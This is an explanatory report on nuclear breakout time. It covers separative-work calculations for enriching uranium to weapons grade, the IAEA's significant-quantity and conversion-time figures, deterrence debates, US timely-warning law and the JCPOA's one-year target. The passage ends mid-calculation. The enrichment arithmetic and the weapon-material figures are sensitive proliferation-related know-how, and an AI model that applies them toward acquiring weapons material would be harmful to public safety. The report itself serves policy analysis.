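# Nuclear breakout time and the debate over its worth

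## What breakout time measures and how it is calculated

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium, or enough plutonium, for one nuclear bomb, counted from the start of the attempt. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and most writing about it concerns Iran. In 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. American officials defended the agreement largely by arguing that it would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By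 May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

Policymakers like breakout time because it reduces a technical programme to a number of months, which seems to show how long they have to act. The number's usefulness depends on the inputs used to calculate it.

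### Start and finish

The word "breakout" used to have a broader meaning. *Slinking Toward the Bomb* (Allison, 2012) described it as a mad dash to complete and test a first bomb before other nations could stop it. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes legal breakout, in which a state abandons its commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, from technical breakout, in which it confronts the world with a weapons capability it already has.

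The debate over the JCPOA settled on a narrower definition of breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* measures breakout time only until the state has enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal, build an explosive assembly and produce a warhead that a missile could carry.

Analysts agree less about when to start counting. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, counts from when production of weapons-grade uranium begins. Others also include the days a plant's operators would need to rearrange their equipment beforehand. Those days hardly matter if breakout would take a year, but they could double an estimate of a week.

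Breakout time also measures only capacity. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that every country has a breakout time, whether or not its leaders want a bomb.

### Uranium, centrifuges and the significant quantity

Natural uranium contains two main isotopes, which are kinds of uranium atom with slightly different weights. About 0.7% is uranium-235 (U-235), which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238 (U-238), which cannot. Enrichment means raising the share of U-235. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and bomb designers normally want about 90%, called "weapons-grade" in this report.

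Because the isotopes are chemically almost identical, plants separate them by weight. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall tube spinning at high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and two streams come out, one slightly richer in U-235 and one slightly poorer. Because the difference is so small, operators connect many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. Iran's cascades have about 170 centrifuges each. The gas going in is called the feed, the enriched gas coming out is the product, and the depleted remainder is the waste, or "tails".

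The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Samore notes that the main difference is how the operators connect them, so even a purely civilian enrichment plant has a breakout time.

To define one bomb's worth of material, most estimators use the "significant quantity" set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. This is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. In the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, it is 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or above) and 8 kg for plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Iran never had a plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel, so estimates for Iran concern uranium.

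Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how often to visit a plant, so that nobody could divert that much between two visits. It is not the least a bomb can contain, though people often read it that way. The US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra visits. A skilled designer can also build a bomb with less than 25 kg of U-235, and needing less material shortens the breakout time.

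The 25 kg figure can refer to U-235 or to total uranium. Uranium enriched to 90% must weigh 27.8 kg to contain 25 kg of U-235 (25 ÷ 0.9). Samore instead counts 25 kg of 90% uranium, which contains only 22.5 kg of U-235 and lowers the requirement by a tenth. The gas weighs roughly half as much again as the uranium in it because it also contains fluorine.

### The arithmetic

How long the enrichment takes depends on how much work it requires and how much work the plant can do in a year. Engineers measure both in separative work units (SWU).

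The calculation begins with a mass balance. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns it into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with U-235 concentrations x_F, x_P and x_W. No uranium disappears on the way, and no U-235 does either:

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W)

Effort is harder to pin down than mass. A centrifuge full of pure U-238 spins exactly as it would with a mixture inside and enriches nothing. A fair measure of the machine therefore cannot depend on what happens to be in it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains. The physicist Paul Dirac solved this in 1941 by assigning every mixture a "value" according to its concentration x:

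V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The function equals zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs towards either end of the scale, so almost pure U-238 has a high value just as almost pure U-235 does. It measures how thoroughly sorted the atoms are, whichever isotope dominates. The separative work in a job is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

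SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

The shape of the function V(x) comes from a wartime argument about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In 1942, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls worked out how much the entropy changes when a device separates a mixture very slightly. They divided that by the share of atom pairs that are unlike, reasoning that effort spent on two identical atoms is wasted. V(x) is the function whose curvature (its second derivative) matches the result, 1/(x(1 − x))². The physicist Jeremy Bernstein retraced the derivation in *SWU for U and Me* (2009) and could not see why the division by pairs should apply to a centrifuge, which does not work on pairs. He still accepts the formula, but cautions that it gives the minimum work and that real machines need more. Separative work is useful in practice because it is proportional to the total flow of gas through an ideal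 cascade and therefore, according to an MIT course note, to the energy and capital required. A job that needs twice the SWU takes twice as many machines or twice as long.

Take natural uranium at 0.711% as the feed, 90% as the product and 0.3% as the concentration left in the waste. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg of product. Each kilogram needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg, of feed. The whole job therefore takes in about 6,062 kg of uranium and leaves about 6,035 kg of waste. The three values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Multiplied by their masses, before rounding, they give

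49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360 SWU

or about 193 SWU per kilogram. Nearly all of the total comes from the waste, six tonnes of uranium from which the plant has stripped a little over half the U-235.

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers roughly 1 SWU a year. The JCPOA let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. Five thousand would supply 5,000 SWU a year, so producing the 5,360 SWU needed for breakout would take 5,360 / 5,000 = 1.07 years, or about thirteen months.

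### Why the starting stock matters so much

A state that holds enriched uranium has already done part of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Henderson at the Washington Institute ran several cases through a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the American physicist who designed the first hydrogen bomb test. In the table below, the rows for natural, 3.67% and 19.75% feed with 0.4% waste use the per-kilogram figures from those runs, and the other rows use the formula above. Every row is for producing 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, and the last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year that works perfectly from the first day.

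| Feed | U-235 left in waste | Uranium fed in | Separative work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 13 months |
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.4% | 8,000 kg | 4,730 SWU | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 0.4% | 760 kg | 1,760 SWU | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 0.4% | 130 kg | 490 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 0.4% | 42 kg | 120 SWU | 9 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4 to 5 days |

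The work required falls from 5,360 SWU to 62 when the starting material is 60% enriched, because nearly all the unwanted U-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 U-238 atoms for each U-235 atom. That number falls to 26 at 3.67% enrichment, four at 20%, and fewer than one at 60%. Most of the U-238 is therefore gone before the uranium is enriched enough for a power station. Bernstein's *Another Dirac* (2010) compares the process to looking for needles in a haystack, which become easier to find as the hay thins out. Samore estimates that enriching natural uranium to 4.5% takes about 75% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about 90%.

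The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser therefore call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), another American think tank, uses the phrase in its attack on the American negotiating position. (Kerry was the US secretary of state.) Limits on centrifuges alone would do little to lengthen breakout time if the state could keep a large stock of enriched uranium, so the JCPOA capped the stock as well. Iran's later accumulation of 60% enriched uranium shortened its breakout time.

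Part of the gain in the last row comes from leaving more U-235 in the waste. A state with plenty of 60% feed can extract only the U-235 that is easiest to separate and leave the waste at 20%. This takes half as much work as depleting the waste to 0.4% and uses only about 7 kg more feed.

### What estimators have to assume

The formula is exact, but several of its inputs are judgements. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) calls breakout time "estimated rather than calculated" because experts with the same data reach different answers. According to the Arms Control Association's paper, estimates based on the IAEA's June 2020 report ranged from three to six months.

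Each centrifuge's output is the most obvious of these inputs. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from the closing stage of the JCPOA talks, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspection department, put the IR-1's average output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. He assumed that producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 SWU, and found that 6,500 IR-1s at the higher rate would need about nine months if they started with natural uranium. At the lower rate they would need slightly more than a year, a difference that could affect whether a deal was judged good or bad.

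The IR-1's performance has a long public record. The Arms Control Association mentions over a decade of IAEA reports and a *New York Times* account of an IR-1 cascade that the United States keeps to test its assumptions. Iran's newer models have no comparable public record. Heinonen rates the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, while Henderson rates it at 3 to 5.

Estimators must also choose the concentration of uranium-235 left in the waste. Raising it from 0.3% to 0.4% with natural feed saves about 12% of the enrichment work but uses about a third more uranium, so the fastest setting depends on how much feed the state has. Cascades set up for reactor fuel are connected differently from those set up for weapons-grade uranium, so estimators must also judge how quickly technicians could change the connections and how many machines would break in the process. Some uranium will also be lost. Most published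 figures assume none of the problems, including sabotage, that troubled Iran's programme for years.

Those optimistic assumptions make the estimate too short, but the usual assumption that the state adds no centrifuges during the dash can make it too long. Adding machines can greatly reduce the time needed. The American Enterprise Institute's Critical Threats Project (2012) calculated how long Iran's underground plant at Fordow would need to turn 141 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20% into enough material for one warhead. Between May and August 2012, Iran installed 1,076 more IR-1s there, roughly doubling the plant, and the estimate dropped from 95 days to 47. Breakout time therefore depends as much on how many spare machines a state owns and how soon it could connect them as on how many are already running.

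Samore compares estimating breakout time to predicting how fast an athlete will finish a race they have never run. The comparison is fair for the exact number of weeks, but it overstates the uncertainty about the order of magnitude, because no plausible choice of waste level or breakage rate would reduce the thirteen months in the table's first row to the few days in its last.

### From gas to a bomb

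At the end of the breakout time, the state has enriched uranium in the form of gas. To make a weapon, its engineers must convert the gas into metal, then cast and machine the metal into a core. Iran's past work concerned an implosion device, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes the core until a chain reaction takes hold. For such a device, the engineers would need the explosives, the detonators and a source of neutrons to start the reaction. A missile warhead must also be small and light. The work that follows production of the material is called weaponization.

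Published estimates of how long weaponization would take Iran run from about six months to two years. Crisis Group gave 6 to 18 months in 2015. Around the same time, US intelligence agencies judged that it would take a year, and a State Department official repeated that figure to the Congressional Research Service in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining the change. Israeli estimates have been longer. A senior officer in Israeli military intelligence said in October 2020 that weaponization could take up to two years, though a device for a test might take less than a year.

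The spread reflects disagreement about how far Iran got before it suspended its weapons programme, the AMAD Plan, in 2003. Samore reads the documents that Israeli agents took from Iran in 2018 as showing that Iran had a workable implosion design and had tested its components extensively, but stopped before a full trial with a dummy core. The Congressional Research Service, relying on IAEA reports, says that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system and may lack experience with uranium metal.

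The IAEA publishes a much shorter figure that is easy to misuse. Its "conversion time" for highly enriched uranium in a pure compound is one to three weeks, which is the time a state would need to process the material if it had prepared everything else. The figure assumes that every workshop already exists, that the staff have rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that the non-nuclear parts are finished and tested. It excludes transport and final assembly.

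Adding breakout time to weaponization time can mislead because a state can do much of the weapon work while the centrifuges are running, or before they start. In 2015, US intelligence assumed that Iran would do both jobs in parallel, so a year for the material and a year for the rest came to about one year in total. A state that prepares early saves time but gives foreign intelligence services more to find. If Iran had enough enriched gas within a week and had not begun the other work, weaponization would take up nearly all of the time needed to build a bomb.

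### One untested bomb

The strongest objection to the definition is that it counts only one bomb. FPRI argues that rushing to produce just one significant quantity would be absurd. Without a test, the country cannot be confident that its design works, and others may doubt that it has a weapon at all. If it tests, it uses up its only bomb and reveals its intentions without gaining a deterrent. Enough material for two bombs would suffice only if the test succeeded, and even enough for three would be risky. FPRI therefore distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, the standard figure, from "effective" breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a country to be reasonably confident of ending up with a usable weapon.

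People on opposite sides of the JCPOA debate made this objection. FPRI thought that talk of Iran being eight weeks from a bomb made a weak agreement look good, while Crisis Group, which wanted a negotiated settlement, thought it made a reasonable agreement look dangerous. Crisis Group also observed that requiring two bombs doubles the estimate. The Arms Control Association, which supported the JCPOA, called it highly improbable that Iran would leave the Nonproliferation Treaty to build only one bomb.

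The objection is a strong account of how a government would reason. A government that rushed to make bomb fuel at inspected plants would risk sanctions and possibly air strikes, and one untested device would do little to protect it from either. Samore describes a "window of vulnerability" between the exposure of the effort and the first credible arsenal. However, the doubling holds only when every bomb starts from the same feed. Samore estimated in 2022 that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in a few weeks from its 60% stock, but would need a few months for the second because it would have to use 20% uranium. With a larger 60% stock, the second would follow almost as fast as the first, and the objection would be much weaker.

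Defenders of the measure can accept most of this and still want to end the count when a country has enough material for its first bomb. Producing that material is the hardest and most expensive step for most countries, and it happens in large plants where inspectors can count centrifuges, weigh the stock and sample the gas. Weaponization needs far less space. The Arms Control Association, which has doubts about breakout estimates, accepts that the later steps are easier to hide and their progress harder to quantify. Samore expects that Iran would quickly move weapons-grade uranium from the enrichment plants to secret sites, where an attack might miss it. A government that waited for signs of a finished warhead might no longer know where the material was.

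The measure also suited bargaining, because negotiators can write a limit on centrifuges or kilograms of gas into an agreement and have inspectors check it, which they cannot do with an engineer's knowledge of implosion. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time had been "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks. American officials claimed more in public, where they often made a one-year breakout time sound like the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

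## Earlier rules built on warning time

Arms control analysts were arguing about the value of warning half a century before the talks with Iran. In 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about whether anyone could detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would deter a government from cheating only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh the gains. He made the case to a wider audience in January 1961 in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

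### Iklé's question

Iklé looked at the choice from the violator's side. A government tempted to cheat has to consider how likely others are to find out and how they would respond. Inspectors can affect only the likelihood of detection. If the government believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", even near-certain detection will not stop it.

He then considered the possible reactions. World opinion would turn against the violator, but only briefly. The injured country could impose political or economic sanctions, but he expected these to trouble cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The injured country's leaders might also hesitate to risk other policies to punish an evasion that had already succeeded. He doubted that sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

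The mildest military measure is to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. If one side tests in secret, for example, the other resumes testing. Iklé thought this a poor deterrent. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since a violator would be ahead if undetected and no worse off than before if caught. On those terms, a violator could expect to gain from cheating unless detection was certain.

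To deter a violator, the injured country therefore had to be ready to go further, giving up negotiated restraint and building up its forces until the violator regretted cheating. Iklé called this a "double sacrifice" for the injured country, because its citizens would have to pay for more arms and live with a more dangerous military competition. Democratic leaders would need public support for this, and he thought they might not get it. The public might not find the evidence authoritative and impartial, and doves would resist military measures for fear of nuclear war.

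If Iklé was right, the value of extra months of warning depends entirely on what governments would do with them. Critics of the JCPOA repeated this point in 2015.

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Brad Roberts (2001) asked whether this pessimism still held after forty years. Some changes had made enforcement easier. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many of which had standing bodies to deal with suspected violations. The most serious violators were now Iraq and North Korea, so a military strike no longer meant risking nuclear war with the Soviet Union. All five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council had joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. In 1992 they had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace, the language the Council uses to justify force.

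Other changes had made a response harder to organise. A violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only the violator's neighbours, whereas Soviet cheating on an agreement with Washington could threaten the United States directly. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's weapons, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. America's allies had also come to distrust its evidence. The Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration had apparently failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

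After the 1991 Gulf War, an unusually united Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its unconventional weapons, and for several years it backed the inspectors it sent there. Then some permanent members put renewed oil trade ahead of disarmament, and by early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action. When Roberts wrote, a new inspection body had still not sent anyone into the country. China had ruled out sanctions on North Korea, and many saw war as the only alternative to the deal that Washington negotiated in 1994. Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without a change of regime. He concluded that the setting was different from Iklé's, "but the problem itself has changed hardly at all".

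Iklé had worried mainly that governments would do too little about a real violation, and North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, bore out that fear. Governments can also go to war over a violation that does not exist. The American-led forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 found no active nuclear programme.

### What inspectors mean by "timely"

IAEA inspectors have a narrower task than the one Iklé described. They try to discover whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use before it can turn that material into a weapon. To plan their work, they use the conversion times described earlier, which assume that a state has everything ready to make the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives one for each kind of starting material:

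| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in pure compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235, or thorium | 3 to 12 months |

The previous edition of the IAEA's glossary, from 2001, linked these figures to inspections through the "detection time", the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. This was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. Taken literally, the rule would have required inspectors to check plutonium oxide every one to three weeks, spent fuel every one to three months, and low-enriched uranium every three months to a year. The agency accepted longer delays in countries where it had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials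 or activities, since such a country would have no hidden workshop ready to receive the diverted material.

Frequent checks are meant to catch an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once. A state might instead remove a little at a time, so inspectors also compare a plant's records and measurements over a longer period to see whether a bomb's worth has gone missing.

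The IAEA now adapts its inspections more closely to each country. Under its older criteria, it assumed that any state might already have the facilities to convert diverted material. Analysts now trace how a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, and use this to decide what to inspect and how often. They consider only what is technically plausible, not whether the state wants a bomb.

Conversion times are much cruder than breakout estimates because they don't account for how many centrifuges a state owns. Uranium enriched to 19.75% falls in the table's last row, with a conversion time of at least three months. Yet the 5,000-SWU plant described earlier could enrich enough of it for one bomb in about five weeks, and the metal parts could be ready one to three weeks later.

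The IAEA expects its inspections to have "a significant deterrent effect through the risk of early detection", the assumption Iklé had questioned. In the 2001 edition, the agency added that deterrence would be stronger "the more the State wishes to proceed undetected", but it dropped this qualification in 2022. A government prepared to break out openly has less to fear from inspectors. They can report what it is doing, but other governments have to decide how to respond, if necessary through the Security Council.

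### The American timely-warning test

The US Congress tried to ensure that warning would come early enough for a response. Its main concern was reprocessing, in which a plant chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. By the IAEA's estimates, this reduces the time a state needs to make bomb parts from months to weeks. The United States generally had the right to stop other countries from reprocessing American-supplied fuel, but it rarely used that right. Eldon Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, quotes an earlier legal study that found officials approved requests "almost as a matter of course".

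The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set a stricter test. It covered requests to reprocess fuel at plants that had not handled power-reactor fuel before the Act, and requests to transfer more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons. Before approving a request, the secretaries of energy and state had to find that it would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give "foremost consideration" to whether there would be "timely warning to the United States of any diversion well in advance" of the time the country could make a bomb. The energy secretary then had to explain the decision to two congressional committees and wait at least 15 days while Congress was in session.

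According to the Senate report on the bill, the warning had to leave enough time "to permit an adequate diplomatic response". Greenberg points out that this American test is more demanding than the IAEA's goal of timely detection. Inspectors can meet the IAEA's goal by discovering a diversion at any point within the conversion time, even if the bomb parts are almost finished.

At first, officials judged each request separately. In 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would offer some countries long-term approvals instead. Two years later it gave Sweden and Norway 30-year permission to send American-supplied fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, though they still needed separate approval to bring the plutonium home.

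In November 1987 the administration sent Congress an agreement with Japan that went much further. It allowed Japan, for 30 years, to reprocess the fuel on its own territory and bring back plutonium from Britain and France without asking again. The approval even covered Japanese plants that had not yet been built.

The Departments of State and Energy maintained that the agreement passed the timely-warning test. They argued that they could consider "a broad range of technical, political, and other factors" because the law did not specify what information to use. They accepted that Japan had enough material for a bomb and had, or could obtain, much of the necessary technology. But they said it would have to reassign key staff and acquire specialised equipment and production facilities not available in Japan. They expected the United States to notice these preparations in time to respond.

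The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion in its legal opinion *B-230201* (1988). It agreed that officials could consider politics when this helped them spot a planned diversion or judge how quickly diplomats could respond, but not to avoid a technical estimate of how long Japan would need to make a bomb. GAO also doubted that anyone could predict Japan's technical abilities, the quality of inspections and Japan's relations with Washington over the next 30 years.

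The length of the approval was the agreement's weakest point. GAO acknowledged that Japan lacked some of the equipment it would need, so a purely technical estimate might have shown enough warning in 1988. But nobody could make such an estimate for plants whose safeguards had not yet been worked out.

The dispute was also about how much weight the law gave to warning time. Some treated it as a binding condition, so that officials had to refuse a request if they could not count on enough warning. Jonathan Bingham, one of the Act's main sponsors, opened a 1978 hearing of the House Subcommittee on International Economic Policy and Trade by stating that transfers "must assure timely warning". Leonard Weiss, who had worked on the issue for Senator John Glenn, another sponsor, concluded that the test was essentially technical. Greenberg also argues that Congress would have had no reason to mention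 timely warning separately if it covered the same political considerations as the overall judgement of risk.

Others saw warning time as one factor among several. The phrase "foremost consideration" gives them some support, because it implies that officials may consider other things. The Senate report listed some, including a country's commitment to non-proliferation, the stability of its government and its relationship with the United States. On this reading, the administration could have argued that Japan's reliability made up for a short warning. Instead, it counted political reliability as part of the warning and declared the requirement met. That was harder to defend, because a government's friendliness does little to show how much time there would be if its policy changed.

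The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the defense secretary opposed the agreement, and majorities of the Senate and House foreign affairs committees asked the president to renegotiate it. The administration overrode this opposition, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Congress could have blocked the agreement, but a resolution of disapproval failed in the Senate by 53 votes to 30 in March 1988. Japan's parliament ratified the agreement in May.

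No court decided which reading of the law was correct. In 1985 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements, ruling that the dispute was a political question. In its 1996 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, the United States consented for 30 years to reprocessing at any plant Euratom chose. By then, in Greenberg's view, the 1978 controls were "only a distant memory". Congress had never specified how many weeks or months of warning were needed, which made it easier for each administration to claim that its agreements provided enough.

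## How one year became the target for Iran

The 1978 law left American officials to decide how much warning was enough. In the nuclear talks with Iran, the Obama administration decided that any agreement had to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The one-year minimum first appeared in public as something the White House might settle for, but about twelve months later the British foreign secretary was calling it a red line.

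### From compromise to red line

The talks built on an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, which Iran and the six powers reached in November 2013. It froze most of Iran's programme while they negotiated a permanent deal. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, diluted half of its 20%-enriched stock and converted the rest into a form that is harder to enrich further. *Uranium*, a chapter in an assessment of the JCPOA, puts Iran's breakout time at one to two months before the interim agreement and two to three months in 2015.

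The one-year figure seems to have come from Gary Samore, who had recently left his job coordinating White House policy on weapons of mass destruction. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, traced it to an interview he gave to Bloomberg View in January 2014. Samore thought the administration would "settle for" a year's notice of a breakout, which would leave "more than enough time to destroy the facility" by military action.

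Others proposed a shorter breakout time. In early 2014 Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until June 2013, recommended at least six to twelve months, which he thought would mean cutting Iran's 19,000 centrifuges to a few thousand. On 8 April John Kerry told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iran was then about two months from having enough material for a bomb. According to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014), he suggested that the administration would try for more than a year, but he also mentioned six to twelve months as a possible aim.

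By October Kerry had dropped the lower range and pledged "a minimum of a year", which would give the six powers "the opportunity to respond". Chin and Lincy point out that Kerry, unlike Samore, did not mention force. In January 2015 Kerry's deputy, Antony Blinken, told the Senate committee that the administration's "entire focus" was on keeping Iran from making enough material for a bomb in less than a year. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, described the year as the six powers' "key red line". FPRI expected the one-year figure to be Kerry's main selling point with a sceptical Congress, because it seemed so tangible.

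### Why not nine months, or fifteen?

At a background briefing in Switzerland on 16 March 2015, a reporter asked how one year became the target. PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?*, a column hostile to the talks, quoted the answer. The official, who spoke anonymously, first said "I actually would have to go back", because the decision was so long ago. The official then described a secret American model and "very complicated calculations", which government laboratories and outsiders with security clearances had checked.

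That explains how the Americans worked out which limits would produce a year, but not why they wanted a year. A centrifuge expert can calculate how long Iran would need to break out. How long other governments would need to agree on a response is a political question, and the official offered no calculation of it. Chin and Lincy had concluded a month earlier that the reason for the one-year figure was "not clear".

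In *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, a Brookings Institution paper, Einhorn (2014) expected that if inspectors caught Iran breaking out, other governments would turn first to the IAEA's board, the Security Council and new sanctions. That could take many months. A military strike would also look more legitimate if they had already tried the alternatives. A government that planned to take these steps before using force would therefore want far more time than the strike itself required.

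Even so, Einhorn thought there was "no definite answer" to how long the breakout time should be. He wanted to convince Iran's leaders that an attempt to break out would fail. If they expected inspectors to catch them early and other countries to punish them severely, a shorter breakout time might deter them just as well. They could never be sure of having the whole period, because someone might attack soon after discovering the attempt. Einhorn left the choice to "a political judgment" about the whole package.

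There was also pressure to keep the target short, since every extra month meant fewer centrifuges for Iran. Einhorn calculated that Iran could keep between 2,000 and 6,000 IR-1s with a breakout time of six to twelve months, provided it also reduced its stocks of enriched uranium. A year was at the long end of the range discussed outside government, and it still left Iran with several thousand machines. No official gave this as the reason for choosing a year, but it would explain why Samore described the target as a compromise.

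### Six secret models

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear laboratories, led the technical work. The department had taken part in the talks since they began in autumn 2013, according to the Arms Control Association. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a physicist, joined in person in February 2015, at the same time as Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization.

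On 17 March, the day after the reporter's question about the year, another senior official described the modelling in more detail. Iran Watch's transcript, *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), lists seven laboratories that contributed, including Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge, as well as two plants that make parts for American nuclear weapons. Whenever the negotiators considered a combination of limits, technical staff checked that it still gave the required breakout time. Laboratory experts who had no part in the negotiations reviewed some of the proposals, as did people outside government with the necessary clearances.

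The other five powers had their own models. As far as the official knew, none of the six had shown the others how its model worked. They exchanged proposals, analysed them separately and compared the answers, which the official called "remarkably similar". They shared their results with Iran, but not the models. Reporters asked twice what figure Israel had reached, but the official would not say.

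The agreement among the six makes a large American error less likely, but it is weaker evidence for any assumptions they shared. All of them could draw on the same physics and the same IAEA reports on how Iran's centrifuges performed, so they could have reached similar answers even if, for example, they had all underestimated what Iranian engineers could do in an emergency. The official conceded that outsiders did not yet have the information to judge the American figures, but expected them to have enough for "independent analysis" after a deal.

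### Trading centrifuges against uranium

A target in months let the negotiators concede something on one limit if they recovered the lost time on another. In the official's words, "if something is kind of given here, it's got to be offset someplace else". Einhorn had described the main trade a year earlier, saying that Iran could run more centrifuges if it kept less enriched uranium, and vice versa.

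When the negotiators finished the JCPOA in July 2015, Iran had about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m. Roughly 9,900 of the IR-1s were enriching uranium. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz, its main plant, for ten years. About 1,000 more IR-1s stayed at the underground plant at Fordow, where Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years. The rest went into storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring.

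The uranium limits were to last 15 years. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It had nearly 12 tonnes of low-enriched uranium when the deal was made, and had to dilute or sell the excess. Uranium in finished reactor fuel did not count towards the limit, but Iran agreed not to build a plant that could turn fuel back into gas.

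We can check the one-year claim with these published limits and the formula for separative work given above. The earlier example, in which 5,000 IR-1s needed thirteen months, assumed that Iran would start with natural uranium and leave waste at 0.3%. Starting with the permitted stock would shorten that time.

Uranium makes up 67.6% of the weight of the gas, so 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium. Producing each kilogram of uranium at 3.67% takes 8.2 kg of natural uranium and leaves 7.2 kg of waste. The formula puts the work already done on that kilogram at

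3.03 + 41.55 − 39.92 = 4.66 SWU

The whole stock therefore represents about 940 SWU. It contains only 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of what one bomb needs by the IAEA's measure, so Iran would have to feed in about 4.4 tonnes of natural uranium as well. The work remaining would be

5,360 − 940 = 4,420 SWU

If each of the 5,060 centrifuges delivers 1 SWU a year, the plant can do 5,060 SWU a year. At 0.9 SWU each, it can do 4,554. The breakout times are then

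4,420 / 5,060 = 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months

4,420 / 4,554 = 0.97 years, or slightly under twelve months

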